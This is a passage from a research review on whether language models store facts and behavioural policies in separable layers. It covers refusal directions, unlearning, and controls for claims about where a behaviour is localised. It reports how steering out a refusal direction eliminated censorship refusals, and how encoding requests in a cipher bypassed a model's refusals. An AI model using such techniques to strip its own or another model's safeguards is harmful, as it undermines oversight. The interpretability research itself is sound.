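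These experiments fill only part of the "Policy" row of the invented table. The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the results are little evidence about subjects on which a model never does. Even the best method left some false answers. The smaller model did not reveal 27% of the facts. It may lack these facts, may still suppress them, or may simply have mentioned other things. Because the researchers scored answers about the censored subjects, the 73% that it did reveal doesn't show whether honesty training disturbed the model's other facts.

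Frank changed the policy more narrowly in Qwen3-8B by subtracting a single direction, the average difference between the model's activations on sensitive and control prompts. On eight prompts about Tiananmen Square, refusals fell from 100% to 0% as the subtraction grew stronger. Other models classified most of the answers under strong subtraction as direct and factual. Frank treats that finer classification as exploratory, and eight prompts is a very small sample. This intervention also doesn't change the weights, so any correct facts in the answers were already in the model.

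Counting only refusals can make a policy seem to have gone when it has changed form. In a small comparison of Qwen models by Frank, the policy changed from refusing to steering. Political refusals fell from 33% in Qwen3-8B to zero in two Qwen3.5 models, but both newer models received the maximum score of 5 on an automated measure of how far their answers steered the reader.

### What post-training changes

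Developers change many policies at once when they turn a base model, which has had only pretraining, into a chat model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked how this affects facts, the representation of truth, and refusal. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of each with one that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage of post-training.

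For facts, one study used pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", which the model labelled true or false. The study patched the residual stream from the true statement into the false one, one layer and token at a time, and mapped how far each patch moved the label towards "true". In the Llama models, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements.

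The correlations make the agreement look closer than it is. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1, then set values below 0.5 to zero. Two maps that are mostly zero, with high values at the same few tokens, will correlate strongly even if the important layers differ somewhat. On some sets, individual points differed by as much as 0.5. Replacing the whole residual stream also can't distinguish a layer that retrieves a fact from one that passes it on, as Nief and colleagues pointed out.

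In another experiment, Du and colleagues moved activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones.

The comparison between truth and refusal is more direct, because the researchers found a direction for each in the same way, by subtracting one average activation from another. The truth direction was similar before and after post-training. A probe built from the base model classified statements in the instruction-tuned model within 4 points of that model's own probe on all six test sets. The refusal direction transferred much less well:

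| Direction used in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| From the same model | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT model | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests. Its "refusal direction" is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which may represent harmfulness more than refusal in a model that rarely refuses. The finding could then mean that post-training created a refusal direction rather than moved an existing one. The base direction also transferred in part, since adding it to the SFT model made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

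With those reservations, the results support separation in one direction, because post-training changed refusal greatly while the model's way of representing truth stayed much the same. Du and colleagues add that a developer could therefore correct a fact in the base model and transfer the edit to the chat model, but they did not report trying this. A good way to run the missing half of the two-way test would be to apply a ROME edit from the base model to the chat model and count the chat model's refusals before and after.

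### Losing a fact or learning not to say it

If a model stops saying that the capital is Lumo, it may have lost the fact or learned a policy of not stating it. An apparent fact edit in the test could therefore be a policy edit. Researchers make the same distinction when studying unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model.

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been fine-tuned to unlearn knowledge. They restored activations and weights from the original model to see which changes had made the knowledge disappear. Fine-tuning had mostly altered how the model retrieved the knowledge and had not erased it from the weights. Much of the effect came from MLP activations at the very end of the network. The change in retrieval also affected unrelated knowledge and abilities.

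In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to edit the components that store a fact. They compared training components that strongly affected the output with training those that seemed to look up the fact. Training the lookup components had fewer side effects, and the edits held up better when the question took another form and were harder to reverse by retraining.

This seems to conflict with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't identify which layer to edit. But they measured whether an edit succeeded, which it can at many locations. The location may matter more for whether the old fact can be recovered later. Guo and colleagues also selected components by their role in recall, which is a more specific criterion than a large tracing effect.

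A direct question about the capital is therefore not enough for the two-way test. The researcher should also ask indirect questions, change the format, and briefly retrain the model on other facts about Norvessa to see whether it answers Lumo again. If it does, the edit probably hid the fact rather than removed it.

### A gate that depends on recall

Some policies can't be independent of facts because whether they apply depends on which facts the model has learned. One example is declining to answer when the model lacks the relevant facts. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about people. It describes internal features that favour declining and are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress them and the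 model answers. When the name is invented, the default features stay active and the model declines. The researchers could change whether the model answered by strengthening or weakening these features.

Here the gate responds to whether the model recognises the name, even if the model lacks the particular fact. Anthropic's researchers suggest that some false answers arise when the name is familiar enough to suppress the default of declining but the model doesn't know what was asked. An edit could cause the same mismatch. If a developer deletes the fact about Norvessa's capital but leaves the country's name familiar, the model might invent a capital instead of declining. If the developer adds the capital without making the name familiar, the model might decline a question it could have answered correctly.

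The work on Claude did not test these predictions with edits. If they are right, teaching a model a fact sometimes requires changing a gate as well. A full-stack adapter may do this without anyone noticing, while an edit to one matrix may not do it at all. The two-way test would also be harder to score, because a model that has learned about Norvessa should stop declining questions about Norvessa's capital if its old policy is working correctly.

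### Comparing depths

The methods described so far don't show a clear boundary between the layers that hold facts and those that hold policies. If there were one, a developer could keep edits apart just by choosing different layers. In this table, relative depth is the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model.

| What the method picks out | Model | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
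| ROME's fact edit | Llama-2-7B | 5 of 32 | 16% |
| ROME's fact edit | GPT-J | 5 of 28 | 18% |
| ROME's fact edit | GPT-2 XL | about 18 of 48 | 38% |
| MEMIT's fact edits | Llama-2-7B | 4–8 of 32 | 13–25% |
| MEMIT's fact edits | GPT-J | 3–8 of 28 | 11–29% |
| MLP block that transfers most refusals | Llama-3.1-8B pair | 8–11 of 32 | 25–34% |
| MLP block that transfers most refusals | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B pair | 8–11 of 28 | 29–39% |
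| "Safety layers" | Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 of 32 | 19–44% |
| Refusal gate | Phi-4-mini | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Refusal gate | Qwen3-8B | 17 of 36 | 47% |
| Refusal gate | Gemma-2-2B | 13 of 26 | 50% |

Frank gives 33% for Phi-4-mini, but layer 13 of 32 is 41%.

Fact edits and refusal sites in the table overlap in relative depth. ROME's edits in Llama-2-7B and GPT-J are shallower than all the refusal sites, but its edit in GPT-2 XL is at the same relative depth as the refusal-bearing block in the DeepSeek pair and close to the gate in Phi-4-mini. MEMIT's range in GPT-J also extends to the depth where the DeepSeek block begins.

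Most rows come from different models, so even this comparison is unreliable. Only Llama-2-7B has figures for both facts and refusal. MEMIT's range and the chat version's safety layers share layers 6 to 8, and they would still overlap if one team had counted from zero and the other from one. Using MEMIT on the chat model would therefore change MLPs in layers that other researchers freeze to preserve refusal.

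The gates in the table may not be typical either. In five of the models that Frank only screened, the candidate gates have relative depths between 79% and 99%.

The position of facts varies just as much, since facts can be edited at many layers, and recall of fine-tuned facts in Gemma and Llama depended largely on the last quarter of the layers. Depending on the method and the model, the evidence places facts below, beside or above refusal gates.

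### Directions, components and token positions

Two edits to the same layer don't necessarily interfere. A layer contains millions of weights, and an edit can change what it does for a few inputs while leaving the rest nearly the same. For example, a ROME edit changes the MLP's output by a vector d at the subject's key and by s(k) times d at any other key k, where s(k) depends on how closely k resembles the subject's key.

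Suppose a refusal gate in a later layer responds to a direction g of length one in the residual stream. The direct effect of the fact edit on what the gate receives is

change = s(k) × (g · d)

The edit can therefore leave the policy largely unchanged if the keys on policy prompts differ from the edited key, which makes s(k) small, or if the new vector is nearly perpendicular to the direction the gate responds to, which makes g · d small. If, for example, s(k) were 0.05 and g · d were 2% of the length of d, the gate's input would change by only 0.1% of that length. A g · d this small would not be unusual, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

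But this covers only the direct effect. Layers between the edit and the gate also respond to d, and they may turn a harmless difference into one that affects the gate. Trained directions are also far from random. Training an adapter on a policy may reuse a direction that the model already uses for many things, because that is easiest to learn, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment. Low overlap between directions is encouraging, but the researcher still has to measure the behaviour.

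Dividing the model into attention and MLPs separates facts from policies no better than dividing it by depth. ROME writes facts into MLPs, and Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights also carry most of the refusals that a transplant can transfer. Attention heads extract facts, and the refusal gates are also attention heads. The same MLP transplant can also have different side effects in different models. On one benchmark, it transferred 11 of 30 mistaken refusals in the DeepSeek pair and none of 5 in the Llama pair, though five prompts are too few to establish much.

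Individual components may be more useful. Frank taught models a substitution cipher in the prompt and used it to encode requests that they would normally refuse. Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 encoded requests. When Frank inserted the gate head's activation from the unencoded version, an automated check counted 58 refusals, though human raters did not verify the count. So one head could restore much of the policy without any change to the weights. The same intervention restored no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even with ten heads. Frank did not measure the effect on facts in either model.

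Token position gives another way to keep edits apart. ROME's vector first appears at the end of the subject's name, while Zhao and colleagues found the refusal representation at the end of the chat template. A fact edited through enrichment and a refusal may therefore depend on computations at different tokens. This separation is lost if the model recalls the fact at the last token, where it also starts its reply. Even when the positions differ, editing a matrix can affect both, because each matrix processes every token. The edit has little effect at other positions only if the keys there differ enough from the edited fact's key.

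Directions and keys seem the most promising of these options because, unlike a layer number, they determine which inputs an edit affects and what it adds. The choice of layer still affects what the model can learn there, as the experiments with localised adapters showed, but it isn't specific enough to guarantee that a fact and a policy can be edited separately.

### Building the separation in

Instead of looking for a boundary in a finished model, developers could try to create one during training. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for this in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary training lets every example update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each update by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, weight i changes according to

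θ_i ← θ_i − η × m_i(x) × ∂L(x)/∂θ_i

where L(x) is the loss on example x, η is the learning rate, and the mask m_i(x) is 1 if this example may change the weight and 0 if it may not. The developer could let examples about Norvessa update one block of MLP units and examples of the email rule update another.

Cloud and colleagues used the method to confine a capability to a chosen part of a network, then removed it by deleting that part. This worked even when they routed only a limited share of the relevant examples. In a follow-up, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues reserved some weights for a particular kind of text, such as biology articles, and deleted those weights after training. The deleted knowledge was harder to restore by retraining than knowledge that a standard unlearning method had suppressed.

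This method comes closer to separation by design than any choice of adapter layers does, but a fact and a policy are harder to separate than two subjects, because the developer has to label the examples and a single example can teach both. For example, a request for an email to the mayor of Norvessa's capital that omits the mayor's name involves both the fact and the policy. The method also cannot separate what the model already learned in pretraining, such as a head that detects whether a request names someone.

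The mask controls which weights an example updates, but those weights can still use what the others compute. In the forward pass, both blocks read from and write to the same residual stream. If the email rule learned to rely on something the fact block adds to the stream, deleting the fact block would damage the rule even though the two share no weights.

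## How far can a claim about layers be trusted?

A claim that a behaviour sits in certain layers can be wrong even if every measurement behind it is accurate. Often the study lacks a comparison, such as the same edit at randomly chosen sites or the same training on an unrelated task. Where researchers have made these comparisons, some claims have held up, but many have turned out weaker than they looked.

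### The same edit at random sites

A successful edit does not always show where a behaviour is encoded. Researchers often check a proposed location by editing it. For example, they may infer that a few attention heads encode truthfulness if changing them makes a model more truthful. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes a case where this inference fails.

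The starting point was inference-time intervention, an existing method for making models more truthful. It trains a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, then selects the heads with the most accurate probes, here 16 of the 1,024 in Alpaca-7B. As the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average output for true ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The main score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

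Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and the selected heads did far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This made the selected heads look special at first, but edits to other heads could have failed because of poor vectors. The probes and the added vectors come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor vector.

To separate the two, they trained the best edit they could find at each site. If o is the combined output of the heads in a layer, and W is the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream, the edit adds

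(a · o)Wb

to the stream. Training sets a and b, but b can be non-zero only for the heads under test. With the 16 selected heads, the edit worked about as well as training the output matrices for all the heads. With the same random sets as before, it often worked just as well.

Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of the edits matched the full training, though none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the model's heads would work. But the edits are not fully confined to one head, because only b is restricted to it, while a can use the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. The result shows that changing the output of any one of many heads can make answers more truthful, but not that each of those heads has all the information needed to do so.

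A successful edit therefore shows that editing that site can change the behaviour. As Hase and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the site is necessary or the best one to edit. The same limit applies to the repair that replaced 17 heads in a model trained on bad medical advice, since a different set of heads might also have restored safe answers.

### When the choice of heads matters

*LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) reports that choosing the right attention heads does help. The method first trains a scaling vector for every head, with a penalty that favours changing only a few. It keeps the heads with the largest scaling vectors, 3% of them in the main tests, and then trains a constant vector to add to the output of each head it kept.

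With at most 500 training examples per task, this method raised Llama 2-7B's average score on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tests to 74.3%, compared with 46.4% for inference-time intervention (ITI). Much of the gain must come from training the vectors, because the method also did substantially better than ITI when it used the heads ITI had selected. But heads selected for one task worked better on that task than heads selected for a different task.

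This is compatible with Wang and Veitch's findings. The vectors that Yin and colleagues add are constant, whereas Wang and Veitch's edit varies in strength with the layer's activity, which may help it make up for a poor site. Yin and colleagues also scored TruthfulQA by multiple choice, and on that measure Wang and Veitch found a slight advantage for the selected heads too. Wang and Veitch's main negative result concerns answers that the model writes itself. Heads selected for a different task are also a different baseline from random heads. And because Yin and colleagues select heads by training them, their result is better evidence of where training is useful than of where the original model stores a behaviour.

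A stricter comparison takes the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) made this comparison in Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They looked for heads that affect how the model responds to evidence. They varied the numbers of Bs and Cs in prompts made of repeated letters and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed.

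They then silenced eight of these heads while the model judged, from reports in ordinary English, whether one of two states had more support than the other. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Silencing the same number of random heads in each layer lowered it by only 0.8. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter. It also shows that layer numbers can be too coarse, because silencing the selected heads did about ten times as much damage as silencing other heads in the same layers.

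Even these locations depended on the form of the prompt. Silencing a single head removed about 91% of the effect of changing the counts when all the Bs came before the Cs, but when the Cs came first, silencing 12 heads removed about 66%. When eight heads selected for one order were used to reproduce the effect in another, the scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than doing nothing. A location found with one prompt format may therefore be wrong for another, even in the same model.

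### Layers that compensate for each other

Removing a component and measuring the loss may not show how much it contributes, because other components may change their outputs in response. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could therefore make a model robust to missing parts.

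Suppose a layer adds 4 points to the score for a refusal, and after its removal a later layer adds 3 points more than usual. The score then falls by only 1 point:

measured loss = direct contribution − compensation = 4 − 3 = 1

A researcher who looked only at the loss would greatly underestimate the first layer's importance. Compensation is also one reason the effects of separate blocks may not sum to their combined effect, as in the transplants by Zong and colleagues.

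McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLPs lower the score of the most probable next token, which could hide a loss in a similar way. If an earlier layer stops promoting that token and the late MLPs then lower its score less, the final score falls by less than the earlier layer had contributed.

Neighbouring layers can oppose each other even in an intact model. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, the two additions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not generally oppose each other. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was missing after 5% of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it during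 training.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the next layer was responding to the previous one by multiplying a layer's contribution by values between 0 and 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed it. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer could add something in the missing direction, especially in the earlier layers. They caution that this puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the compensation may have a different cause from the ordinary correction.

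The correction is also selective. Suppose a layer adds a small vector Δ to the stream, and the next layer responds by adding λΔ. What remains is

Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ, the proportion by which the next layer changes a layer's addition, for the directions most prominent in that layer's contribution. If λ is −1, the next layer cancels the addition completely, and if λ is 0.5, the addition grows by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5. Some of what a layer writes therefore lasts only until the next layer, and a probe placed between the two could detect information that few later components receive.

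The exceptions were the GPT-2 and Phi families. Meng and colleagues mainly used GPT-2 XL in their work on causal tracing, so the pattern of effects they found may not hold in models whose neighbouring layers partly cancel each other.

### Finding a fact in order to remove it

Some unlearning methods change only the parameters thought to store a fact, with the aim of removing it and sparing everything else. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on such methods and concludes that restricting unlearning to selected parameters does not reliably indicate that the knowledge will be removed effectively.

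The more robust edits in *Mechanistic Unlearning* support a more favourable view, but both results can be true. Restricting an update to a few weights doesn't guarantee a good edit if the method has selected the wrong ones, and a better selection method may still help.

It is hard to tell which methods select the right weights, because nobody has an independent way to know where a real model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that scoring methods by how closely they agree with the location an attribution method picks is circular, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

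*LACUNA* avoids the problem by choosing which parameters will store the knowledge before training the model on it. In the running example, a researcher could allow only a selected set of weights to change while the model learns that Norvessa's capital is Lumo, and then check whether a localisation method finds those weights. If it doesn't, the method is at fault, because the researcher knows where the fact was stored. Even a method that passes this test may fail on a fact from ordinary training, which could involve many more layers and rely on weights that also do other things.

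### From one model to another

A result that is correct for one model may not hold for another. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured how much their results depended on the kind of lesson and how much on the model. They had 75 profiles of localised scores minus full-stack scores, from three training runs for each combination of five kinds of lesson and five models.

They divided the variation among these profiles according to

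profile = overall average + lesson effect + model effect + remainder

The kind of lesson explained 25.0% of the variation and the model explained 34.2%, leaving 40.8% unexplained. Five groups with random labels would explain about 5% on average (4/74), so both the lesson and the model matter. But you can tell more about a profile from the model it came from than from whether the lesson was a fact, a policy or something else.

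That doesn't necessarily mean that the difference between facts and policies changes from model to model. Suppose we score each lesson by how much better late adapters do than early ones. All the numbers here are invented:

| | Facts | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 20 |
| Model B | 10 | −10 |

The model explains 69% of the variation in this table, and the lesson explains the other 31%. Yet facts favour late layers by 20 points more than policies do in both models. If the scores were instead 20 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 20 in model B, all the variation would come from the combination of model and lesson, and neither would explain any of it alone. Facts would then favour late layers more than policies do in one model and less in the other.

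The remainder therefore matters most for whether a layer map generalises. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's decomposition, it is 40.8% and combines real differences of this kind with differences between training runs. We can't tell from that figure alone which is larger, but the two could be estimated separately because each combination was trained three times.

The model's share also depends on more than where models learn things. If the training budgets chosen for Llama were too small for another model, that model may have learned little even with adapters in every layer, and subtracting its full-stack scores would then give an unusual profile. The percentages apply to these five models and five kinds of lesson, and a different selection could give quite different percentages.

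### Layer numbers and relative depths

Applying a finding to a model with a different number of layers requires deciding which layers correspond. Ramnauth and Scassellati match layers by relative depth, which assumes that every stage of processing lengthens in proportion to the number of layers. Matching by layer number instead assumes that the stages keep their length and that any extra layers come after them. There is no strong reason to expect models to follow either pattern.

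Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, provide an example. They gave four models multiple-choice questions and applied each model's final output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, to see how the model would rank the options if it stopped there. They define the decision layer as the one where the average rank of the option that the model eventually chooses improves most. The last column shows where it would be if Llama's relative depth held for the other models:

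| Model | Number of layers | Decision layer | Relative depth | Layer predicted from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 18 | 56% | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 63% | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 25 | 69% | 20 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 40 | 32 | 80% | 22 or 23 |

For Granite, the prediction is off by nine or ten layers, and Llama's layer number would be off by fourteen. An adapter in the last quarter of the layers would come well after this point in Llama but include it in Granite, so "late" would mean something different in the two models.

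The decision layer's position was fairly stable within each model. It was the same for all four sets of questions in Qwen and Mistral and varied by one layer in Granite, while in Llama it was layer 18 on three sets and layer 23 on the fourth. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also fine-tuned Qwen and Llama with LoRA adapters and describe the decision layer as invariant to fine-tuning. It did not change in seven of eight comparisons, and in the eighth it moved from layer 23 in Llama to layer 18, matching the other three sets. A model can therefore learn to give better answers while the layer at which the answer becomes visible stays the same, as happened when fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on common-sense questions from 80% to 86%.

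"Decision" is a strong word for what they measured, however, because the output matrix shows when an answer becomes readable in the form the model uses for its final output. The answer may be present earlier in a form the matrix can't decode, and later layers can still change it. On one of the sets, Llama's accuracy was 59% at the decision layer and 74% at the end. Like patching a whole residual stream, the readout can't show whether a layer produced the answer or only passed it on. Testing that would require an intervention.

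### Late layers change most whatever the task

Researchers can also look for what a model has learned by comparing it before and after fine-tuning to see which layers changed most. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) shows why this comparison can mislead.

Billa ran the same 290 texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much their representations had changed at seven depths. The measure ignores differences in overall size and rotation, so it detects changes in how the texts relate to one another. A straight line fitted to the seven values has a positive slope if the representations changed more in layers nearer the output.

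The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs, across nine models with up to 350 million parameters. The training tasks included predicting the next token, filling in missing words, and giving two versions of the same text similar representations. These tasks all produced the same general pattern, so finding the largest change in the late layers provides little evidence about what a model has learned.

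Two of Billa's five training set-ups favour the later layers, because one gives the lower layers smaller updates and the other freezes the bottom half of the model. But the slope was also positive when every layer had the same learning rate and when LoRA adapters covered the whole model.

A possible explanation is that the later layers are closer to the output, where training measures the error, and so receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the update to each layer's weights after every training step so that

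‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖ = 0.001

where ΔW is the update and W is the layer's weights. Every layer then changed by the same proportion. The table shows the slopes for training on next-token prediction:

| Model | How attention and the MLP are arranged | Slope with ordinary updates | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | One after the other | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium | One after the other | 0.51 | 0.61 |
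| Pythia-160M | Side by side | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| CodeGen-350M | Side by side | 0.27 | 0.16 |

With equal updates, the pattern disappeared in Pythia, weakened in CodeGen and strengthened in the other two models. Across all the training tasks, it remained in 10 of 12 cases in models where the MLP comes after attention, including the encoder BERT, and in 2 of 8 cases in models where the MLP and attention run in parallel. Unequal updates therefore explain the pattern in some models but not in others.

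Even this rule did not hold for larger models. With equal updates, the slope was 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.10 in OPT-1.3B, so the order was reversed. Billa concludes that the pattern has several causes, whose importance depends on the architecture, task and model size.

A slope that remains after the control still doesn't show that the late layers learned more. Small changes throughout the model could accumulate in the residual stream from layer to layer. Equal changes to the weights also don't necessarily have equal effects on the output, as Billa acknowledges. For some tasks, the early layers normally receive almost no training signal, so the rescaling may mostly have amplified noise there.

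In eight of the nine models, the slope also tended to be steeper for tasks further from the original pretraining, measured by how differently they would change the last layer's representations. None of the runs taught an individual fact or a behavioural policy. But if learning to ask for a missing recipient requires a larger departure from pretraining than learning a country's capital does, the late layers might change more for that reason alone.

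### What each method can support

The right comparison depends on the method. For each method, the table gives the strongest claim that a positive result would normally support, a common overclaim, and a control that would help expose that overclaim.

| Method | Strongest supported claim | Common overstatement | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or other readout | The information is available at this layer | The model uses the information, or makes its decision, here | Test the probe on new topics and with shuffled labels, then intervene on what it detects |
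| Activation patching | Changing this activation changes the output on these prompts | The weights in this layer store the behaviour | Patch separate components as well as the whole stream, and graft the weights |
| Removing a component | The model depends on this component even after others have compensated | A component whose removal does little contributes little | Remove likely substitutes too, and compare with random components from the same layers |
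| Editing at a selected site | One can change the behaviour from here | The behaviour was already stored here | Train equally good edits at random sites |
| Weight grafting or transplantation | These weight changes are enough in this recipient model | These weights contain the whole behaviour | Put the old weights back into the trained model, and test blocks in combination |
| Localised adapters | The model can learn the behaviour here with this amount of training | Ordinary fine-tuning would put the behaviour here | Match adapter sizes, vary the number of examples, and count both kinds of gating error |
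| Freezing layers | Freezing these layers protects the behaviour during this training | The behaviour is in these layers | Freeze the same number of layers elsewhere, and change the training data |
| Comparing layers before and after training | These layers changed most | The model stored the new lesson in these layers | Train on an unrelated task, and equalise the updates |
| Localised unlearning | Changing these weights stops the model from giving the fact on these tests | The model no longer has the fact | Ask indirectly, retrain briefly, and test the method on facts planted in known weights |
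| Comparing depths across models | The effect has a similar relative depth in the models tested | The same depth will work in another model | Locate the effect again in each model, with enough training for that model |
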